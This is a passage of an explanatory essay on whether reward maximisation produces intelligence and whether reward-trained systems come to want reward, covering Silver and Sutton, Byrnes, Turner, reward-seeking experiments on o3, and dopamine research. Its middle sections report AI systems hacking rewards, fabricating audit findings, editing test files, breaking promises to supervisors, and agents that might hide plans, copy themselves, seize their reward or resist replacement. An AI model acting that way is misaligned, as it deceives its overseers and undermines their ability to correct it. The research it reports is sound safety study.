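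Silver and his co-authors do not guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they acknowledge that someone could construct environments where learning fails. They add that an agent can learn from everything it observes as well as from its reward. Sutton told Patel that an agent builds its model of the world by acting and seeing what happens: "It's not learned from reward." If so, reward determines what an agent tries to do, but most of what it knows comes from its other observations.

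### What would count against the claim

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He objected that its proponents offered no specific evidence and kept repeating that known solutions were consistent with it.

This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis in its general form. For almost any ability, we can think of a reward that the ability would help an agent earn. If an agent fails to acquire the ability, a defender can answer that the environment wasn't rich enough or the agent wasn't powerful enough. Silver and his co-authors don't say what result would change their minds.

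The conjecture is testable if researchers choose the environment, the reward and the learning method in advance. They could first build an ability into one agent by hand and measure how much more reward it earns, then train a second agent that starts without the ability. If the second agent's reward levelled off and the ability never appeared, even with a hundred times as much experience, that would count against the conjecture. The evidence would be stronger if the ability appeared as soon as the researchers added a separate objective, such as predicting the next observation.

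Researchers could also remove the reward and keep everything else. If the agent acquired the ability just as well, that would show the reward hadn't been responsible for it.

### What language models learn before any reward

Developers of language models have already run something close to this last experiment. They first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns a great deal about grammar, facts and styles of argument, although its predictions have no consequences in the world.

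This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because reward could be enough without being necessary. But it weakens the case for reward as the best explanation of where abilities come from. *Reward is enough* contrasted a single general reward with a collection of specialised goals. Predicting text turned out to be a single objective that also produces many abilities, and it isn't the kind of reward the paper described.

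Silver and his co-authors wrote that a designer can obtain any behaviour with a reward chosen to induce it, such as a reward for correct sentences. Their stronger hypothesis is that language will arise while an agent pursues something else, such as food. They had therefore already ruled out defending it by calling each correct prediction a reward. Patel suggested a similar defence to Sutton when he described early pretraining as reinforcement learning over a very short horizon.

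Prediction also gives a model much more to learn from than a mark of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information however long the answer is. A 1,000-token text provides 1,000 bits if each token carries one bit of surprise on average.

### How far reward takes a pretrained model

Training AI systems with reward has achieved the most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to test them. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

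Silver and Sutton also quote researchers at DeepSeek, who wrote that they simply gave a model "the right incentives" and it developed its own strategies for solving problems. But the model had learned from a vast amount of text before it received those incentives.

Before training on reward, Qwen-2.5-3B solved 10% of the Countdown puzzles and LLaMA-3.2-1B solved 0.4%. These starting rates matter because GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. If all puzzles were equally hard and each group had eight answers, the Qwen model would initially get at least one right in 57% of groups, and the LLaMA model in about 3%. An untrained network, which writes random tokens, would almost never get one right.

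Pretraining therefore gives a model enough early successes for reward to reinforce. It may also supply abilities that the starting score doesn't reflect. The larger LLaMA-3.1-8B started slightly below the Qwen model but finished well ahead of it after training with GRPO.

The language models that Wei and colleagues trained on maths and command-line tasks in 2026 had already learned from text. Such experiments show that reward can greatly extend existing abilities, but they can't show that reward alone would have produced them. AlphaZero learned from reward without human examples, but only in board games with fixed rules.

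### Does a language model have a goal?

In 2025 Sutton told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and said of next-token prediction, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." A system that predicts a text doesn't influence which token comes next. Sutton argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a language model can't have prior knowledge of what is right.

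Patel replied that models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a maths system can have the goal of finding a proof. He said acting in the physical world is different, because an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience, while a mathematician can work out the consequences of assumptions.

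By accepting this, Sutton limited his argument to pretraining. Once developers reward a model for correct proofs, there is a right thing to write by his own standard, because the reward depends on what the model writes. What the model learned from text is then prior knowledge in his sense, because the model can use it to guess how a proof might go, and a proof checker can test the guess.

He also complained that language models don't learn while people use them, since their parameters stay the same even when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. Patel answered that a model can still adjust within a conversation, for example by abandoning an approach to a maths problem that isn't working. This is a kind of learning, but it doesn't change the parameters, so it can't replace learning over months or years in a job.

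In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sutton says prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but he objects that researchers who were fond of human knowledge have tended to neglect learning in practice.

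### A learner with no human examples

Silver is attempting a more direct test of the 2021 conjecture. Fortune (2026) reported that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, announce Sequoia's investment in the company and describe a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Sovereign AI (2026), a British government body, is also backing the company.

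If a system trained only to maximise reward invented a language or rediscovered the laws of physics, that would be strong evidence that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, because the fault might lie in the learning method or the environment.

The result would also depend on what the designers put into the environment. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". A world with carefully arranged lessons can contain a lot of human knowledge even if the agent never reads a human sentence. If that world is a simulation, Javed and Sutton's objection in the Sequoia podcast also applies. They argue that engineers have to find and fix the ways a simulation differs from reality, and that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world.

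### Rewards from the world

Rewards that a computer can check are harder to find outside games and formal proofs. Silver and Sutton object to the usual method, in which people judge an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it. If an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can't discover a better recipe that the expert doesn't recognise as better. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. Other examples are exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels.

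A single grounded reward might be enough for intelligence, they write, but an assistant has to pursue whatever its user wants. They therefore propose that a neural network should read the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and combine suitable measurements into a reward. (Whether one number can carry several values is the separate objection that Vamplew and colleagues raised.) For a user who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

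$$r = w_1 \times \text{steps} + w_2 \times \text{hours of sleep} - w_3 \times \text{resting heart rate}$$

If the user complains of exhaustion, the system could lower the weight on steps and raise the weight on sleep. The agent maximises $r$, while a slower process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. A little human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning.

Silver and Sutton think this could also make agents safer, because people could correct a bad reward gradually. If people became worried about an agent making paperclips, its reward could change before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising each other's targets when they notice someone gaming the system. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

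### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably be such agents. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposed rewards would make them dangerous. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise without end. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

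Including the user's satisfaction in the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good ratings. As Byrnes argues, adjusting the weights on 100 different measurements doesn't help either if every combination rewards something dangerous.

At present, developers who catch an agent cheating can turn it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while, and to produce impressive and profitable systems. This approach would fail once an agent could foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding its plans or copying itself elsewhere. Silver and Sutton assume, in their comparison with human targets, that whoever sets a target will still be able to change it. They don't explain in their proposal how to ensure this when an agent plans better than the person who sets its target.

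If almost any reward, even one for collecting pebbles, can lead an agent to learn persuasion, technology and business, then the agent's competence is no evidence that its designers chose a good reward.

Byrnes quotes Silver saying on a podcast that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change what it was optimising, though Silver didn't "want to claim that we have the answers". Byrnes replies that the agent could get more reward by controlling the signals of distress than by relieving the distress. He also quotes Sutton questioning, in a talk, the fear of AIs that "don't even exist yet", and points out that Silver and Sutton make detailed predictions about such AIs in their own paper.

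Byrnes has shown how an agent could exploit several plausible rewards, but he has not proved that every reward is unsafe, and he thinks a safe one probably exists. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that human social instincts are an example, since they seem to make most people care about others for their own sake. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls for more researchers to work on the problem.

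A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that bad rewards might limit an agent's abilities as well as its safety. AlphaZero had no way to cheat at the games it learned from, but an agent rewarded for impressive research papers might learn to write convincing papers with false results and never become a good researcher. Byrnes answered that people could withhold the reward until they were sure of the outcome, for instance until a business had earned a billion dollars. He thinks this would work with an agent that can learn from such rare rewards, until the agent can seize control of the reward.

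## Does a system trained on reward want reward?

Training an agent on reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward, because the designer's purpose, the number used in training and the goal the agent learns can all differ. An agent that does want reward has a motive to seize control of it.

### The purpose, the number and the learned goal

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a video game by rewarding it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The reward correctly expressed the designers' purpose, but the agent learned a different goal, and its training score did not reveal this.

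The number can also fail to match the purpose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a restaurant owner who wants contented diners might reward a robot waiter for speed because they believe diners hate to wait. The robot would then rush people who wanted a long, quiet dinner.

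*Two notions of a goal* divides goals into success metrics, which evaluate what an agent does, and target states, which the agent tries to bring about. In the coin game, the success metric was collecting the coin, but the target state was being at the right-hand end. Once training stops, the metric no longer changes the agent, which keeps pursuing whatever target states it has learned.

Here, an agent "wants" a goal if that goal predicts what the agent will do in new situations better than rival goals do. We can test what the agent in the game wants by moving the coin.

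### What a reward changes

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that we shouldn't expect trained agents to care mainly about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose reward over completing the task when it could have only one. For example, someone who cared only about the reward signal in their brain would choose the signal that pizza produces over the pizza itself.

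In Turner's main example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the behaviour, such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so the presses don't strengthen any thoughts about it.

Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to put trash away, so a robot that cares about putting trash away has a reason not to press it. It might still want to guard the button to stop anyone from changing its values, as Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarked, so an agent that seizes control of its reward may not want reward.

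The policy gradient formula supports part of this argument. The return multiplies the change to the network's parameters, but it isn't one of the network's inputs. A reward of 7 makes the parameters move further than a reward of 1, and the network can learn from both without representing either.

Turner has narrowed the argument twice. The original essay said that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. An update changes the parameters to make the rewarded actions more likely, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the computations that led to them. In 2023 Turner added that the essay is about policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

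Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, in reply to the objection that it selects agents that get a lot of reward. Suppose an agent in a maze earns reward only when it reaches the exit, and the exit is the only red object. An agent that wants to reach the exit, one that wants to reach red things and one that wants reward will all earn the same amount, so selecting agents by their scores would not favour the one that wants reward.

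Theorems guarantee that methods such as value iteration will find the policy with the highest return. But Turner argues that if such guarantees applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently pleasurable drug. An agent may have to try everything to find the best policy by experience, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. If a robot never presses the button that gives it reward, training never reinforces pressing it.

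Turner also claims that reward is better understood as a tool for shaping an agent, and that it doesn't express how good an outcome is. This is compatible with the reward hypothesis, because Bowling and colleagues' theorem is about whether numbers can represent a ranking, while Turner is describing how the numbers change a network. Similarly, an exam mark can record how good an essay was and change how the student writes the next one.

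### Agents that plan for reward

Some agents pursue predicted reward by design. They learn a model of their environment, predict how much reward each plan will bring, and choose the plan with the highest total. If such a robot predicts 5 points for putting away five pieces of trash and 100 points for pressing the button 100 times, it will press the button.

In the comments on Turner's essay, jacob_cannell objected that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward itself, and would pursue it. This is right if the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward. But an agent that ranks plans by how much trash gets put away can predict the reward for pressing the button without wanting it.

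Even an agent that ranks plans by predicted reward may not pursue the reward its designers use. The robot has to learn its predictions from experience, and in that experience a press of the button followed every piece of trash in the bin. "One point per piece of trash" and "one point per press" fit that experience equally well. If the robot learns the first prediction, it will keep cleaning even when it can reach the button.

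### When aiming at the grader scores better

The maze argument depends on reward matching the task perfectly, which rarely happens in practice. Suppose a language model trains on 1,000 programming problems, and the automatic tests for 50 of them contain errors and accept only a wrong program. A model that tries to solve the problems as intended passes the tests for 950 of them, while one that works out what the tests will accept can pass them for all 1,000.

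The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on the essay that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour pursuing reward. He thought training would produce an agent that wanted to complete the task instead only if the reward matched task completion perfectly, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

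Steven Byrnes, who later criticised Silver and Sutton's proposals for rewards, answered that training doesn't always select the policy with a slightly higher score. Training methods often include regularisation, which penalises some solutions and could favour a policy that scores a little less. An agent that already cares about the task might also avoid situations in which the reward doesn't match success at the task. But Byrnes would have defended only the claim that trained agents don't necessarily pursue reward, which is weaker than Turner's conclusion.

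The weaker version is easier to defend, especially for language models. Turner's robot learns about trash first and about its training only later. A language model is trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so it can reason from the start about what a grader will check. If that reasoning improves its score, training can reinforce it. Turner acknowledged not having analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained model.

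The same difference weakens Turner's comparison with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making them care only about that. For most of history, people couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it.

### An auditor that learned to raise alarms

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, October 2026) describes a case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Rosu and Wang wanted to train a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviours. Their first rewards included a score for how concerning the findings were and a pass or fail grade on models in which they had planted a behaviour.

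The auditor hacked both rewards by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. False alarms earned a high score for concern, just as a real discovery would have. The auditor was meant to find out the truth about a model, and an auditor that reports problems everywhere is useless for that.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This was harder to exploit, but they also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. Their best auditor, trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

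The auditor may have hacked its reward out of an acquired habit of writing alarming reports, just as the agent in the coin game acquired a habit of running right, so the hacking doesn't show that it wanted reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing reward hacking with reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it. An agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward without seeking it when it learned to go round in circles collecting points, with no concept of a reward. A model seeks reward without hacking when it considers cheating on a programming test, decides that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly.

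Reward hacking also doesn't have to spread to other kinds of behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to hack rewards became more misaligned in unrelated situations. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder outcome from training two models on programming tasks they could cheat at.

Ordinary test scores may not reveal either problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence or editing a score they had access to. Their normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common.

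### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to help users. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties preferred. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models couldn't just copy the behaviour. The researchers didn't put the grader's preferences in the prompt because models often recognised this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

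Teaching a model only what the grader liked wasn't enough either. If it learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code, it might infer that users preferred them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wanted double quotes and users wanted single quotes, and the other learned the reverse. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which the two copies used double quotes, the gap in favour of the grader is

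$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

If the first copy uses double quotes 80% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 1.39 − (−0.41), or about 1.8. A model that ignores the grader and follows users would have a negative gap.

They tried the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

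The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers compared all six pairs of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law) on three matters of coding style. They trained two copies for each comparison, making 36 models per version of o3 and 144 in all.

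Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often on average, whichever party it was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but much less certain on longer programming exercises.

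A choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In one condition the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they said the reverse. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

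| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the big change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. After that, it usually gave up the task, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task done. This is close to Turner's test of whether an agent prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

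It still doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own goals. They also count attempts to please a monitor after training, when no reward is involved.

They found a similar pattern in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks, and both had learned to edit the test files. On one matter of style, the average difference between the two copies rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for the other model, Kimi K2.5.

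Some evidence also suggests that thinking about the grader helps a model score well. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward during training fell. This is what one would expect from Christiano's argument.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the documents may have changed more about the models than their beliefs. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had warned that these explanations would be hard to tell apart, because they had to adjust their own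 documents and training extensively to get reliable results.

### Why varied training might matter

Differences between training runs could explain why some models seek reward and others don't. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

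Suppose a developer trains a model on a million attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds of task, the model gets 100,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a separate habit for each. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 1,000 attempts at each. In both cases, all million attempts can reinforce the strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Turner's essay had already noted that mazes and sonnets might both reinforce thoughts about reward.

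The strategy also has to be common enough for training to find it. In the earlier example of a policy that goes left or right, the average push towards left is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of going left. The push was 0.25 when both directions were equally likely, but it would be about 0.01, or 25 times weaker, if the policy went left only 1% of the time. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". But in the model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it started very rare.

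Training on varied tasks doesn't favour reward-seeking over every other motive, though, because trying to work out what the user wants also helps with both mazes and sonnets. The advantage of reward-seeking over that motive depends on how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want, so developers could reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking by correcting their graders.

### What the reward hypothesis leaves open

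Even if the reward hypothesis is true, a trained system might not want reward. In the coin game, the designers used a reward that expressed their goal, but the agent learned to run right instead. The agent's goal also fits the hypothesis, since a different reward, 1 point for reaching the right-hand end, would express it.

A system might also want reward even if the hypothesis is false. The owner of the robot with the coloured lights can't express "use the same colour in both rooms" as a Markov reward, but could train the robot with a rough substitute. A capable enough robot might then learn to aim at whatever earned a high score. What a system learns to want depends on its training method, starting abilities and experience, none of which the hypothesis covers.

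Safety researchers who assume that trained systems want reward may put too much effort into finding a reward that would be safe to maximise. Even a perfect reward wouldn't have prevented the mistake in the coin game. These researchers may also overlook similar motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take seriously a wider class of motives that training could favour, and that these carry different risks. For example, a system that cared about remaining in use might behave well for its graders and then resist being replaced.

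Some proposals depend on developers being able to choose between such motives. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, also from Redwood Research, suggests that if flawed training will produce a bad motive, developers should try to make it a harmless form of reward-seeking. For this to help, they need to know which motive their training produces.

Researchers who assume that systems don't want reward may trust good behaviour too much. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved a model's results on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas it wasn't trained on. The model may have acquired those traits, but a model that had only become better at guessing what graders like could also do well on the tests, and might behave differently where it expected no grader.

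Researchers could help distinguish these cases by training two copies of the model on contrasting documents. One set would say that graders reward flattery while users want frank advice, and the other would say the reverse. If the model wants to please graders, only the first copy should start to flatter. If it wants to please users, only the second copy should. If it values frankness itself, both copies should stay frank.

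## Do animals and people pursue a single reward?

The reward hypothesis covers all goals and purposes, including those of animals and people, whose rewards no engineer chose. The best-known evidence that brains use anything like Sutton's reward comes from studies of dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release into other parts of the brain.

### Dopamine and surprise

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings of monkeys' dopamine neurons with temporal-difference learning, which uses the error in each prediction of reward to correct it. Suppose a light comes before a drink of juice worth 1 point. At first the monkey doesn't expect the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned that the light predicts juice, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs at the light, and the error at the juice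 is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons fired more after unexpected rewards and reward-predicting cues, did not react to fully expected rewards, and fired less when an expected reward was missing. *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning* (Sands, Batten and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in healthy people, based on dopamine measured in the lining of the nose. As people learned, the dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it, both for drinks and for money.

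Dopamine can also cause learning. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts food, and experimenters add a new cue alongside it, the rat learns little about the new one because it already expects the food. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the new cue.

These findings are strong evidence for a learning mechanism, but much weaker evidence for a single goal. A shopkeeper who checks the till each day to correct a forecast of the takings cares about takings, but may also care about the customers. Similarly, an animal could use prediction errors to learn about several things at once. Dudhabhate and Costa describe proposals that different dopamine neurons serve several value functions in parallel. One reason is that dopamine neurons can respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected,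 even if the two are about equally large, whereas a brain that predicted only one number would register no error in that case.

### Dopamine that isn't about reward

Many dopamine signals don't follow reward closely. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) reports that the size of the expected reward affected dopamine at only 17 of 37 recording sites in monkeys. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to food. Dopamine tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues as well as their later errors in predicting reward.

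Dopamine can even teach an animal to repeat an action regardless of its value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go to one side after high tones and to the other after low tones. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives signals about sound. Dopamine there rose when the mice moved, and it did not change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. The rise became smaller as the mice learned the task and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise.

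We would expect this from an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. If the brain gives a left turn a 50% chance and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.5. With a 90% chance, the error is 0.1.

When Greenstreet and colleagues triggered this dopamine as the mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make the same choice after similar sounds. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice also didn't prefer places where they received the stimulation, so it doesn't seem to have worked as a reward. Nine mice that had lost the dopamine neurons serving this region learned more slowly than five control mice and never performed as well.

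This signal can't replace reward, though. In a simulation, a learner with only action prediction errors never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and then reinforced its own random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors succeeded, and one with both learned faster. In the real mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum consistently affected choices only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

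Reward may establish a behaviour that repetition then maintains. Someone who sets off for work on a Saturday by mistake is following a habit that once served a purpose, but the trip serves none. Such habits limit how much behaviour reward can explain. They don't refute the reward hypothesis, because it is about goals and a habit doesn't have to serve one.

### Ten times fewer lessons

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the standard account of how animals learn from reward. Two groups of 19 thirsty mice heard a tone before receiving sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, 600 seconds apart. The first group needed an average of 94 trials to learn that the tone predicted sugar water, excluding two mice that never learned, while the second needed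 only 8.8. The total training time was about the same, so the extra trials seem to have taught the mice nothing. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group, 3.6 instead of 36.

In standard temporal-difference learning, the modeller chooses the step size, and nothing ties it to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues attribute their result to retrospective learning, in which a reward prompts the animal to learn which cues came before it. The animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rarer.

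Researchers still disagree about this explanation. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards, which weakened the link between a cue and its reward. Extra rewards without a cue weakened the link more than extra rewards with a different cue. They took this as evidence that animals learn by predicting forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as similar. If so, a reward after either cue would help preserve the original link.

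The outcome of this debate matters more for the value function hypothesis than for the reward hypothesis. If animals learn efficiently by working backwards from rewards, the brain provides weaker support for Sutton's favourite method. But both sides are trying to explain how animals learn what leads to reward, and neither explanation shows whether reward is all that animals want.

### Where an animal's reward comes from

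A program learning to play a video game receives a score from the game, but an animal receives only sensations from its environment, such as the taste of an apple. Its brain has to work out how good they are. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?*

One answer is that evolution designed the reward, as an engineer designs one for a robot. This is plausible for hunger and fatigue, but a fixed list of good sensations isn't enough to define the reward, because a hamburger is worth more to a hungry person than to someone who has just eaten, and may be worth nothing to a vegetarian.

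A defender of the reward hypothesis can treat hunger as part of the environment. Haas (2023) explains in *The Evaluative Mind* that the environment in reinforcement learning is whatever the agent can't change at will, which often includes parts of the agent's own body. Tastes might also be part of the environment. According to Taha's report of the Toronto session, Sutton and Haas observed that someone who likes pizza can't decide to dislike it.

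Juechems and Summerfield think this reply becomes harder to defend for moods and moral attitudes. I agree, at least if the aim is to understand a person's purposes. We can still write down a reward if we treat a vegetarian's convictions as part of the environment, but those convictions are among the purposes we wanted to explain, and moving them there leaves an "agent" that only chooses actions.

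### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the needs of the body. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near their desired levels, or setpoints. If $h_i$ is the current level of variable $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its setpoint, the animal's drive is

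$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

where $H$ stands for all the levels together, and $m$ and $n$ control how the needs combine. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

When $m$ and $n$ are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoint. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. If it drinks 4 units of water, the drive falls to 3, so the reward is 2. Eating 3 units of food instead would reduce the drive to 4, for a reward of 1, so the animal should drink first. Without the hunger, the same drink would reduce the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. The hungry animal's smaller reward fits evidence that one strong need reduces the appeal of satisfying another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

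An animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body stable, but only if it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the path between them makes no difference. An animal whose drive goes from 5 straight to 0 earns 5 points. One whose drive first rises to 9 and then falls to 0 earns −4 + 9 = 5 points as well, even though it may have come close to death. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second animal earns only −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1. In general, for any discount factor γ below 1,

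$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The animal can't change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so it can increase its return only by keeping later drives low, especially in the near future.

In the AIhub interview, Sutton said that homeostasis and reward maximisation are alike in one sense and opposites in another, because only a reward maximiser has to find out what to do. But Keramati and Gutkin proved that reducing an error and maximising a reward can be the same task. Having to find out what to do is a real difference, but more between animals and thermostats than between homeostasis and reward maximisation.

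In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and a cue always came first. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up at the cue, before the alcohol could cool them, whereas a simple thermostat turns on the heat only after the room gets cold.

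The older theory that animals act only to reduce their drives could not easily explain why they like saccharin, which contains no calories, or why food delivered straight to the stomach is often unrewarding. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the benefit from taste and smell, before digestion. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it to the stomach. Yet the animals stopped seeking water after the same total amount, whichever way it arrived. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect a benefit that it doesn't provide. An animal can therefore maximise its estimated reward and still harm its body.

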